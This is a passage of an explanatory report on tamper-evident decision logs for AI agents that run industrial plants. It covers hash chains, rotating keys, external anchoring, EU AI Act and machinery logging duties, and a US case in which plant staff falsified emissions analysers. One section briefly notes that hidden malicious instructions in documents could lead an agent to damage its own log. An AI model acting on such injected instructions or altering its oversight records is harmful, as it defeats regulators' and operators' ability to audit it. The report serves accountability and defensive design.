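The scale has no level for a log whose fingerprints are held by someone other than its owner, although that is the step that would constrain this owner. Nian and colleagues do warn against late repairs. A signature added today does not show whether the record was intact yesterday, so a company that signs its database after hearing of an investigation has proved very little.

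Signatures are also vulnerable to an intruder who steals the key. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001; first version 1998) addresses this by changing keys over time, so that a stolen key cannot be used to forge older entries. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee with first defining this property for logs.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, combines a hash chain with a key that changes after every entry. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret starting key, A₀. For entry j, the logging machine uses the current key, Aⱼ, and the latest hash in the chain to compute a message authentication code, a fingerprint that only somebody with the key can produce. It then hashes the current key to get the next one, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ. An intruder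 who breaks in after entry 500 can't reverse the hash to recover earlier keys, so they can forge entry 501 but not entry 499. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can compute every key and check every entry.

Ma and Tsudik found that an intruder can cut off the newest entries in this scheme undetected, because the trusted machine has no record of how many there should be. They proposed combining the signature of each new entry into one running signature and erasing the individual ones, so that a shortened log no longer matches. They also considered requiring entries at a fixed rate, but rejected this as wasteful because most logs record events at irregular times. An agent that decides every 30 seconds already works at a fixed rate, so its log should gain 2,880 entries a day. If a day's log stops at 2,700, the company has to explain why.

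Disposable keys protect less well against tampering by the company itself. They work only if the recorder erases each old key, and a company that controls the recorder from the first day can copy A₀. Crosby and Wallach assume that nobody can trust the party that keeps the log, and conclude that outsiders must hold some of the evidence.

### Lodging fingerprints with outsiders

Anchoring means lodging a fingerprint (a hash) of the log with an outside party, so that the log's owner cannot rewrite it unnoticed. Only the fingerprint is shared, so the documents themselves stay private. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), a company called Surety has run a hash chain since 1995, and its current hash was still appearing in The New York Times in 2018. To falsify an old document in the chain, a forger would also have to alter the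 copies of the newspaper in libraries. Haber and Stornetta proposed the method in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). They wanted to make back-dating infeasible even if the time-stamping service colluded with the forger.

If the power plant had lodged the log's root hash with an outside party at 15:00 on the day of the violation, the edit a week later would be detectable. The altered log would produce a different root hash, even if the forger had recomputed the chain and renewed the signatures.

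Anchoring also exposes a company that shows different histories to different people. Suppose the plant gives the regulator a log showing that the calibration was overdue and gives its insurer one showing that it was up to date. Both logs can have unbroken chains and valid signatures, so the regulator and the insurer can detect the fraud only by checking their logs against the lodged root. Crosby and Wallach also describe a method in which readers exchange signed roots and demand proof that each extends the last.

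Somebody has to do this checking regularly. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log's keeper can tamper undetected with any entry it knows nobody will examine, so a log that nobody audits is not tamper-evident.

An owner could still run two recorders from the start, lodge roots from both and later disclose whichever log looks better. Bindschaedler and colleagues expect each recorder to have a published identity. Under their scheme, if two roots for the same batch appear under one identity, the earlier root counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour. That does not help if nobody knows which identity belongs to which plant. A regulator could solve this by registering one recorder for each installation before the agent takes control.

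### Detection rates and costs in tests

To find out what each layer contributes, Bindschaedler and colleagues built five versions of their recorder, starting with a plain text log and adding one layer at a time. They then tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two. To imitate a company that keeps two conflicting histories, they recorded one history with anchoring and the other through a separate recorder. The first two versions, which had no hashes linking the entries, detected none of the attacks. The table shows the share of attacks that the other three detected.

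| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing different histories | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed edits and deletions only at the final entry. The tree caught these too, because the recorder had already fixed the entry's hash when it sealed the batch. There were no false alarms. These results follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The bottom row matters most when the owner is dishonest, because a forger who recomputes the whole log creates a second, internally consistent history.

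With every layer running, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection and the more detailed fields together added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. One event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder also had to seal a batch and sign the anchoring message.

The team anchored its roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can rewrite it. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers based these estimates on assumed fees and the computation that 100 anchoring transactions required on a test network. Fees fluctuate, so both amounts are illustrative.

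An agent that makes one decision every 30 seconds produces 1,051,200 entries a year. At 512 bytes each, they take up about 538 megabytes, and anchoring them on the cheaper network costs about $24. The recorder uses roughly six minutes of computing time over the year.

At this pace, a batch of 100 decisions takes 50 minutes to fill, so the owner has up to that long to rewrite an entry before the batch's root leaves the plant. Batches of ten would shorten this to five minutes and raise the annual cost to about $241. The extra cost seems worthwhile for a plant where an hour's emissions can violate its permit.

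Entries from a real plant would probably be larger than those in the test. The readings and settings from one round of Luo and colleagues' cooling agent, 62 numbers in all, would alone take up 496 bytes at eight bytes each. Even if every entry were ten times as large as in the test, a year's log would take up 5.4 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory card. The amount of data to anchor would stay the same, since each root is 32 bytes long whatever the entries contain.

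The 8.3-millisecond delay that Nian and colleagues measured covers more work. In that time, their own tool, Aegis, intercepts an agent's action, sends it to a checking service, tests it against the rules, and creates a signed and chained record. The figure is the median of 1,000 consecutive trials, and 99% of actions finished within 23.1 milliseconds. The team acknowledges that independent replication would strengthen its case, but even a median ten times longer would take up less than 0.3% of a 30-second interval.

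### What these methods cannot detect

An attacker who controls the machine that writes the log can make it write anything, a limit that Schneier and Kelsey describe and that applies to all of these designs. Entries up to the last anchor remain protected, but all later entries are suspect. The log may not show when the break-in happened, so investigators would have to date it from other evidence, such as login records.

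Someone who steals a signing key can use it on another computer to sign false entries, and the signatures will look genuine. A company could also disown an embarrassing entry by falsely claiming that its key was stolen. Anchoring weakens that excuse, because if an outsider received the entry's root in March, a thief who stole the key in April cannot have written the entry.

These methods do not make a log complete either. If an engineer plugs a laptop into a valve's controller and changes the setpoint, the chain stays intact even though the log has no record of the change. The method proposed by Bindschaedler and colleagues can detect a missing batch but not an event that was left out of a batch. They suggest running the recorder's gateway in a protected part of the processor that lets outsiders verify which software it is running. They have not built this, and it would not detect the laptop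 change, which bypasses the gateway.

An auditor can find such a gap by comparing the log with the valve's measured positions, or with the local controller's own count of the commands it received. A valve movement with no matching log entry suggests that an entry is missing.

A log that nobody has altered can still contain false sensor readings. Anchoring the ammonia entry would prove that the agent received a reading of 20.0 ppm from the analyser, but not that the reading was correct. The same is true when someone deliberately tampers with the instrument, as people have done with pollution monitors. To find the error, an investigator needs a second instrument or a calculation like the one that showed the analyser was reading low.

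A root cannot restore lost entries either. If the company destroys the only copy of the log, the root still proves that the log existed, but nobody can read the entries. An outside party should therefore hold a full copy, encrypted if necessary. The company might also delay its anchors to gain time for editing. If roots are due every 50 minutes, somebody who monitors the schedule can easily spot a late one, but without monitoring the delay could go unnoticed.

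### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

An agent that can write to its own log can damage it by mistake, or because somebody has hidden malicious instructions in a document it reads. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that even the main agent should not be trusted by default, and that each action needs a check when the agent attempts it. Their review concerns software tools, but a plant can have the same kind of checkpoint, like the safety layer in the Korean experiment. The checkpoint is the best place for the recorder because it receives the command the agent actually sent.

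The recorder should run on a separate machine with its own keys and accept only new entries. The staff who maintain the agent should not be able to administer the recorder, because someone who configured the agent badly could then edit the log to hide the mistake.

Ideally, each entry leaves the company's control as soon as it is written. Schneier and Kelsey designed their disposable keys for devices with poor connections, such as electronic wallets that contact a bank only occasionally. They note that the problem does not arise if the device always has a reliable link to a trusted machine, because it can send each entry as it writes it. Most plants have much better connections than those wallets did. A 512-byte entry every 30 seconds is about 17 bytes per second, which almost any connection can carry. If a plant restricts outside connections for security, it can use a link that lets data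 out but not in.

### Who should hold the fingerprints?

Write-once storage is enough for a company that wants to protect its log from intruders or its own staff. Schneier and Kelsey observe that cryptography can only reveal a deletion, and that preventing one takes hardware such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. An intruder on the network cannot erase a printed page, but the owner of the building can shred it, or throw away a write-once disk and record a new one. Crosby and Wallach add that the security of commercial write-only appliances depends on their working correctly.

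A trusted timestamp service receives a hash of the log, adds the time and signs both. This works when the plant and everyone who may later rely on the log have agreed on the service in advance, for instance because a permit names it. A timestamp proves that a log existed by a certain time, but not that it was the only version. A company could have two conflicting logs stamped and hide one.

A public transparency log makes that harder, because everyone can see the full list of roots. The best-known example is for the certificates that browsers use to verify websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs of these certificates that anyone can audit. The logs use Merkle trees to prove that entries have only been added. If a log has issued a promise to include a certificate but cannot prove that it did, the IETF's 2021 draft of the same standard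 treats this as evidence that the log is not operating correctly. Such a log would suit an industry with many plants and several interested outside groups, such as regulators, insurers and residents' groups, but it needs an operator and others to monitor it.

The certificate system also suggests a way to address missing entries. Its designers intend browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that is not in a log, which would force issuers to log every certificate. Similarly, a plant's local controllers could reject any command from the agent that lacks a receipt from the recorder. If the recorder failed, the agent could no longer change anything, so the plant would need to fall back on conventional control and log the switch once the recorder was working again.

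Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a public blockchain only where the parties have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. They argue that the other four options they compared all require such an agreement. They did not test those alternatives, and they left out newspapers, which any reader can also check without trusting the log's owner. Even with a blockchain, readers have to know in advance which recorder's roots to look for.

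A power plant with an emissions permit rarely needs a blockchain, because it already answers to a regulator. It could send the regulator a 32-byte root every hour and get a signed receipt. If the regulator published the roots, neighbours who distrusted both the company and the regulator could check the log against their own saved copies of the roots. A blockchain makes more sense where no common authority exists, for example if two plants on opposite banks of a border river blame each other for the same pollution and neither country accepts the other's records.

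## What do laws and standards require to be logged?

The law requires much less than the eleven fields in the ammonia entry and the hourly log fingerprint that the plant could have sent to a regulator. The most specific logging duties are in the European Union's laws on AI and machinery. As of December 2026, neither set of duties applies yet, so nobody has enforced them and what they require has to be judged from their wording. Pollution permits, vehicle regulations and product-liability law have their own rules on records and disclosure, many of them written for conventional equipment.

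### What Article 12 asks for

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the logging duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. At an industrial site, the provider is usually the vendor and the deployer is the plant operator. A company that builds an agent for its own plant is both provider and deployer.

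A high-risk AI system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must capture events that help people recognise when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, and events that help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For a system that controls a gas network or a waterworks, the provider decides which events are relevant.

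In the ammonia example, Article 12 would probably cover the proposal that exceeded the limit and the valve that stuck, since both are relevant to risk. It is unclear whether it also covers the random seed, the analyser's overdue calibration, or the agent's decision at 14:20 to leave the flow alone, which a provider might not regard as an event. This vagueness can lead a provider to leave out a field, and according to the missing-field result of Nian and colleagues, an authority cannot make up for that omission later.

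Article 12 of the AI Act does not mention tampering. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. At best, this protects a log from intruders but not from the company that owns it, since the owner is not an unauthorised third party. A vendor could probably comply with Article 12 using an ordinary database in which the owner can edit any row.

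### Which plants and machines are high-risk?

An AI system that controls equipment can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. One is under Annex III, which covers AI systems used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble gives the examples of systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

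A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a pressure vessel, or is such a product itself, and EU product law requires a third-party assessment of that product. Annex III does not list refineries, chemical works or waste incinerators, so an agent that runs one would normally come under these rules only through the equipment it belongs to.

Both routes depend on the definition of "safety component", which the EU narrowed in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The provider determines the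 intended purpose.

Most agents now in operation are sold mainly on saving energy. The cooling agent of Luo and colleagues looks like simply performance optimisation, but an agent that strips hydrogen sulphide from natural gas, like the one at Fadhili, would be harder to classify if it ran in the EU. Its vendor could describe it as a way to save steam and solvent, and point out that the plant's safety functions work whatever the agent does. A regulator could reply that hydrogen sulphide is poisonous and that a plant should not rely on its last safeguard. The Commission's guidelines on classification may settle some of these cases, but they were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm alert *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (Paul, Weiss, 2026).

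The definition covers people and property but does not mention the environment, which is a more basic gap for environmental accountability. If an agent's failure would put a power plant over its nitrogen-oxide limit without endangering anyone nearby, the agent could stay outside the high-risk class and need no log under the Act. The Act also requires providers to report serious harm to the environment as a "serious incident", but only for high-risk systems, so this duty would not cover an agent outside that class either.

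Providers of systems listed in Annex III can also avoid the high-risk requirements if they conclude that their system poses no significant risk of harm and is therefore not high-risk. Under the Digital Omnibus, they must still document that assessment and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see their reasoning.

### Six months of logs, and who can demand them

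Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Each company is responsible only for the logs it controls.

The plant operator has to keep the log if the agent runs on the plant's own servers, but the duty probably falls on the vendor if it runs in the vendor's data centre. Flux Point Studios, a vendor that publishes a guide to Article 12, warns that relying on the vendor's logs alone is fragile because a system often outlasts the contract.

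Six months is short for an industrial dispute. Somebody who asks in August about a release in January may learn that the company has lawfully deleted the record. Storage costs do not justify so short a period, since a full year's log fits on a cheap memory card. An authority could argue that a longer period is "appropriate" for a chemical plant, but the company decides first, and the log may be gone by the time anyone challenges that decision.

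Article 21 of the AI Act requires providers to give a competent authority access to the logs they control if the authority makes a reasoned request. Deployers have a more general duty to cooperate. These authorities supervise the AI Act, and the agency that issued a plant's emissions permit is not automatically one of them. The Act doesn't give neighbours a right to see the log. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but excludes critical infrastructure. Companies that break their duties as providers or deployers risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for smaller firms.

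### After a serious incident

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before the investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

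This is weaker than a duty to preserve the evidence. The provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't have to wait for their permission, and the rule covers the AI system without mentioning its log. It also applies only to changes made as part of an investigation. An agent that retrains every day, as the Trane cooling agent did, routinely replaces its own model. Unless the company archives each version, the model that caused an accident could be lost within a day, arguably without breaching Article 73.

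The Digital Omnibus allows the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, to order a company to retain any data and documents needed to assess compliance. This power covers only systems that the AI Office supervises, and the Omnibus leaves critical infrastructure and most AI in regulated products to national authorities. The AI Act gives those authorities no equally explicit power to order preservation, although their general investigative powers or national law may allow it.

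### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, delays the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties for systems listed in Annex III, including those in critical infrastructure, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Omnibus attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

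Many systems will remain exempt even after the later dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sells one unit in November 2027 can go on selling identical units for years without adding a log. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include a municipal waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

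It is less clear what counts as a significant change in a learned model. The Omnibus refers to changes in design, and a vendor could say that daily retraining does not change the design. A regulator might disagree if the retrained model behaved very differently, but would have trouble showing the change in behavior without a log.

### What machinery must record

Machines containing AI would have come under both the AI Act and EU machinery law. To remove the overlap, the Digital Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products covered by their own sector's law. As a result, Article 12 and the six-month minimum will not apply directly to AI systems that are high-risk because they serve as safety components in machines.

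Those machines instead come under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It defines machinery broadly, as linked parts, at least one of which moves, driven by something other than direct human or animal effort. A group of machines controlled as a whole also counts. The regulation excludes seagoing ships, as well as most aircraft and road vehicles, which have their own legislation.

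Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which is separate from the AI Act's Annex III, requires two kinds of record. All control systems, including conventional ones, must have a "tracing log" of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine went on sale. The log must remain available for five years after each upload. Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that can operate with some autonomy must also record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of their software-based safety systems. These data must be kept for one year after collection.

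The one-year record is the closest thing in EU law to a decision log for physical equipment, but it covers only software that performs a safety function. If an agent adjusts a pump to save electricity while separate software stops the pump in an emergency, only the emergency software has to record its decisions. The Regulation also does not define "self-evolving", so a manufacturer that trains a model once and then freezes it could argue that the model no longer evolves and needs no such record.

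Both records exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine with the safety requirements, after a reasoned request from a national authority. An injured worker or a pollution inspector would need some other legal basis to obtain them. Environmental protection is also a minor part of the safety requirements, since the Machinery Regulation applies its environmental requirements only to machinery that sprays pesticides.

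The Regulation goes further than the AI Act on tampering. A machine must collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software, and of changes to the software or its configuration. It must be able to show at any time which safety software is installed. The manufacturer also has to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. So if someone relaxed a safety limit in a machine's settings, the machine should retain evidence of the change. But the Regulation does not mention hashes or signatures, and it does not require anyone outside the company to hold a copy of the evidence.

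The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to add more detailed rules for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These must reflect several parts of the AI Act, including Article 12 on logging, Article 19 on providers' retention of logs and Article 73 on serious incidents, but not Article 26, which requires deployers to keep their logs. The Machinery Regulation mainly addresses manufacturers, importers and distributors, so a factory that buys a robot and stores its logs may have no duty of its own to retain them.

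### Two unfinished standards

Companies usually look to technical standards to find out what a broadly worded law means in practice. If a company follows a standard that the EU has formally adopted for this purpose and cited in the Official Journal, authorities presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Two standards on AI logging are in preparation. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical content, while the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects that content to the AI Act. In June 2026, the international standard was at the final-draft stage and the European one was out for comment.

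The draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers all kinds of AI systems. It describes an entry as typically containing a time, a source, an event-type code, the data and a severity level. Several of its triggers for logging would be useful in a plant, such as inputs outside the system's design range, model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy) and human intervention. It also defines the handover of control between a person and a machine, which would help describe moments like those at Yokkaichi when operators considered stopping the AI.

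However, the draft leaves most of the choices to the company. Risk determines which events to log and how often. Log entries "should" have timestamps, which in a standard is a recommendation; a requirement would use "shall". The clock only has to be accurate enough for the type of event. Logging "can" include checking that nobody has tampered with the data. The company must identify its own requirements for protecting the log's integrity, so a plant could choose hash chains and outside anchoring, or only a password.

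The draft is more demanding about documentation. A company must explain and justify how it decided which events were relevant, how accurate its timestamps are, and how limits on memory or processing power affected the log. It must also specify what happens when something fails, such as when the log's memory fills up. An auditor could use these explanations to challenge a poor choice of fields. It would be important to get them early because, according to the draft's introduction, developers often can't know what is worth logging until a system is running, and by then the first months of decisions may lack a field that somebody needs.

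The German technology association VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the parts of both drafts that deal with practical use. The international draft does not expect companies to keep all logs indefinitely, only those they need for legal or regulatory purposes. It allows outside parties access if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and later delete them. Requiring deletion is reasonable for personal data, but it would be awkward for a regulator that wants to preserve evidence for a trial. The European draft covers how to identify relevant events and what to include in the instructions for deployers, and refers to the international draft for help with implementation.

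A standards catalogue lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. If it is published then, vendors will have less than six months to apply it before the duties for critical infrastructure begin. Machinery manufacturers may rely on the standards adopted for the AI Act until machinery has its own AI standards, so a weak logging standard would also affect machines.

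### Guidance for industrial control rooms

The joint guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published in December 2025 is voluntary, but unlike the AI Act and the draft standards, it was written specifically for industrial plants. Seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom helped to write it.

The agencies advise companies to list every AI component in a plant, along with anything that depends on it, and to log the inputs and outputs so that people can trace the AI's decisions for compliance checks and forensic analysis. They also advise logging the AI under a different identity from human users and other machines. This is easy to do and would settle many disputes. If an agent sends commands through an operator's account, the log will show the agent's actions as the operator's. At the Korean test plant, some setpoint changes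 came from outside the agent's server, and separate identities for each person and program would have made those changes much easier to trace.

The guidance gives less detail on agents that control equipment directly. Its worked example of an audit trail, with timestamps, inputs and outputs, is for software that reads plant data and recommends when to do maintenance. For direct control, CISA and ASD's ACSC mostly recommend caution, including limits on what AI may do without a person involved. They warn that AI decisions can be hard to trace or explain, which complicates audits, and that international AI standards are mostly suited to office computing. They don't specify how long to keep the log or how to make tampering detectable.

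The agencies advise plant operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose the AI features in their products, and to set rules for where operational data go and who may use them. Operators could use the same contracts to require a complete log, a copy of every model version and a right to keep both after the contract ends.

### Drug manufacturing and draft Annex 22

In July 2025, the European Commission published a draft Annex 22 to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, which would set stricter limits on AI in drug factories. Consultation on the draft closed in October 2025, and the final wording may differ. For uses that directly affect patients, product quality or the reliability of data, the draft would allow only models that do not learn while in use and always give the same output for the same input. It would exclude generative AI, including large language models,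 from those uses.

These limits would avoid many of the logging problems in other industries. Because the model has no random seed and is not retrained daily, an investigator with a copy of the approved model and the original inputs can replay any decision. Under the draft, the system should still record during testing which features of the data led to a result and, where applicable, how confident the model was. Where the company relies on a person to review the model's output, it should keep records of that review. The limits would also bar an agent like the one Luo and colleagues built from performing critical tasks in such a factory.

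### What each text demands

| Text and start date | Content | Tamper-evidence | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Events relevant to risk, substantial modification and monitoring; no minimum list of fields for plants | None for logs; general protection against outside attackers | At least six months |
| Machinery Regulation, all control systems: 20 January 2027 | Interventions and versions of safety software | Evidence of changes to software and configuration; no outside check | Five years after each upload |
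| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving systems: 20 January 2027 | Data on safety-related decisions | Same as for other machinery | One year after collection |
| ISO/IEC 24970, 2025 draft, to which prEN 18229-1 refers | Events chosen according to risk; timestamps recommended | Company sets its own integrity requirements; tamper checks optional | Company sets a policy and documents it |
| CISA and ASD's ACSC, voluntary guidance: December 2025 | Inputs, outputs and times, under a separate identity for the AI | No method specified | No period specified |
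| Annex 22, 2025 draft | Test results, including features and confidence; records of human review | Relies on the general rules for computer systems in drug factories | No fixed period |

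## How have automatic records been used to enforce pollution law?

Nobody has yet enforced the European logging duties, but American regulators have required power plants to keep automatic pollution records since the 1990s. Prosecutors have used such records, and proof that people falsified them, to convict companies and individuals. The conventional equipment in these cases recorded what came out of a smokestack or a ship's pipe, as the last field of the ammonia entry does, but almost nothing about why the machinery behaved as it did.

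### What makes a smokestack record usable as evidence

Most fossil-fuel power plants in the United States must continuously measure the carbon dioxide, nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide they emit (US Environmental Protection Agency [EPA], 2021). The detailed rules are in a federal regulation, 40 CFR Part 75, which the EPA issued in 1993 for a programme to reduce acid rain and last revised in January 2008 (EPA, *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers*, 2025).

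Most plants comply by installing a continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS), a set of instruments and software that measures and records a smokestack's pollution around the clock. Under *General operating requirements* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the owner must have the system certified and connect it to software that collects the data automatically.

Instruments drift, so the rules also require checks. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *United States of America v. Berkshire Power Company, LLC* (2016), describes the checks required at a gas-fired plant in that state. Every day the plant ran, its staff had to feed the analysers gas of a known concentration and compare the readings. They could adjust an instrument only towards the known value. Once a year, an independent company audited the whole system. These checks matter in court because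 a company can hardly blame a high reading on an analyser that passed its test that day.

The plant sends its hourly data to the EPA electronically every quarter, and the agency publishes them. A named official is responsible for the plant's compliance. The eCFR's *General recordkeeping provisions* require the plant to keep its measurements and reports for at least three years, six times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

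Whether an emissions reading shows a violation depends on what the plant was doing at the time. MassDEP's *Air Quality Operating Permit* (2020), issued by the Massachusetts environmental regulator to the same gas-fired plant, limits nitrogen oxides to 3.5 ppm over each clock hour when the plant burns gas. The limit does not apply during startup, which ends when the turbine reaches half power and may last up to three hours. An inspector who sees a reading of 20 ppm therefore also needs to know the turbine's load to judge whether the limit applied.

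Companies also use the data to calculate their excess emissions. In January 2026, Shell sent Pennsylvania's regulator a malfunction report on a generating unit at its chemical plant. Shell's *Cogen 3 CEMS Output Data and Excess Emissions Calculations* (2026) lists the unit's nitrogen oxide emissions for every minute from 23:30 on 25 December 2025. The company took 4.2 pounds per hour as the normal level and counted only emissions above it, so a minute at 10.2 pounds per hour would add a tenth of a pound to the total. A higher baseline would have produced a smaller total, so it helps that the regulator received the minute-by-minute data.

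### The price of a gap

A company with something to hide might prefer its monitor to fail at the right moment. Part 75 discourages this by requiring a plant to report a substitute value for every hour without valid data, and the values become harsher as gaps grow longer or more frequent. The eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets these values for nitrogen oxides at a power plant:

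| Share of hours with valid data | Length of gap | What the plant must report |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the last 2,160 valid hours at a similar load |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | 90th percentile of those hours, or the average of the hours just before and after the gap, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the last 2,160 valid hours at a similar load |
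| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | 95th percentile of those hours, or the average of the hours just before and after the gap, whichever is higher |
| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest value in those hours |
| Below 80% | Any | The maximum the unit could potentially emit |

A plant can avoid the substitute values by switching to a certified backup monitor, under the eCFR's *General provisions* for missing data.

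Over-reporting costs plants money because the EPA uses the figures in trading programmes that require allowances to cover emissions. The agency argues that this gives plants a reason to minimise gaps in their measurements, and its figures are consistent with this. From 2015 to 2019, plants measured 99.4% of the hourly data they reported and used substitute values for the rest.

Under the rule, a plant can still benefit from some gaps in its data. For example, a burner fault might raise emissions from a normal 30 ppm to 60 ppm for six hours at a plant without add-on pollution controls. If the monitor is off for those hours and the plant has a good monitoring record, it reports about 30 ppm, half the true level. The first few gaps carry little penalty, but the plant can't do this often because each missing hour lowers its share of valid data.

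Plants with add-on controls, such as an ammonia system, may report lower substitute values in the two harshest bands if they can show that the controls were working during the gap. This gives a plant a financial reason to keep reliable records of its ammonia equipment as well as its stack. A regulator could treat decision logs the same way, assuming the worst about any hour missing from an AI agent's log.

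The 99.4% figure is also limited as evidence of honesty, because it measures only how often the instruments produced data that counted as valid. If somebody alters an instrument and it still passes its daily test, its false readings count as valid too. The rules make gaps expensive, so falsifying readings is a more attractive way to cheat than omitting them, and staff at the Massachusetts plant falsified readings.

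### Who altered the readings at Berkshire Power

The Berkshire Power Company owned the Berkshire Power Plant in Agawam and hired Power Plant Management Services (PPMS) to manage it. Wood Group ran the plant from day to day. PPMS's general manager at the plant gave the orders to falsify the readings. Fred Baker, Wood Group's operations and maintenance manager, passed the orders on, and the instrument technician, Scott Paterson, changed the settings.

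Paterson did this from 2008 to March 2011, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Former Berkshire Power Technician Sentenced for Conspiring to Tamper*. The charges against the two companies cover a slightly shorter period, starting in January 2009. The staff set the oxygen analyser about 0.5 percentage points below the known value of the sample gas and the nitrogen oxide analyser about 0.5 ppm below, and neither change triggered an alarm.

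The motive was financial. The plant's pollution controls were failing because its catalysts were obstructed and one had come loose from its mounting, letting exhaust flow around it. To stay within its permit, the plant would have had to generate less power or shut down for repairs. Until June 2010, it also had an agreement with New England's grid operator worth up to $26 million a year for being available to generate, so time offline was expensive.

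By the spring of 2010, even the false readings were sometimes close to the hourly limit or over it. At least once in May, the staff cut the plant's output because the monitor would have recorded a violation at a higher level. The managers then told them to lower the oxygen reading by another 0.2 points.

This larger error set off warnings in the daily calibration test. Staff avoided these warnings by removing the extra adjustment for the test and restoring it afterwards if they thought they needed it. Later that year, they also changed the settings while the plant was running to keep hourly averages from crossing the limit.

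The annual audits also failed to detect the false settings, because the plant knew the test dates in advance. On about 21 July 2009, Baker told Paterson to return the analysers to their correct values. Outside testers, supervised by state officials, then tested the correctly calibrated system and passed it. Shortly afterwards, Paterson put the false settings back. The plant did the same in 2010.

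### How a false oxygen reading lowers nitrogen oxides

It may seem odd to tamper with the oxygen analyser, since the permit does not limit oxygen. The reason is that a plant could otherwise meet a limit in parts per million by blowing fresh air into its exhaust. To prevent this, regulators convert every reading to what it would be if the exhaust contained a standard 15% oxygen:

reported nitrogen oxides = measured nitrogen oxides × 5.9 ÷ (20.9 − measured oxygen)

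Air contains 20.9% oxygen, and the 5.9 in the formula is the difference between 20.9 and 15. At 15% oxygen, the formula leaves the pollution reading unchanged. At 17%, the exhaust contains more added air, and the formula raises the pollution reading by about half. If the oxygen reading is too low, the exhaust appears less diluted than it is, and the reported pollution is too low.

Suppose the exhaust really contains 15% oxygen and 4.0 ppm of nitrogen oxides. The table uses the errors from the court papers, but the 4.0 ppm is only an illustration.

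| Instruments | Oxygen reading | Nitrogen oxide reading | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
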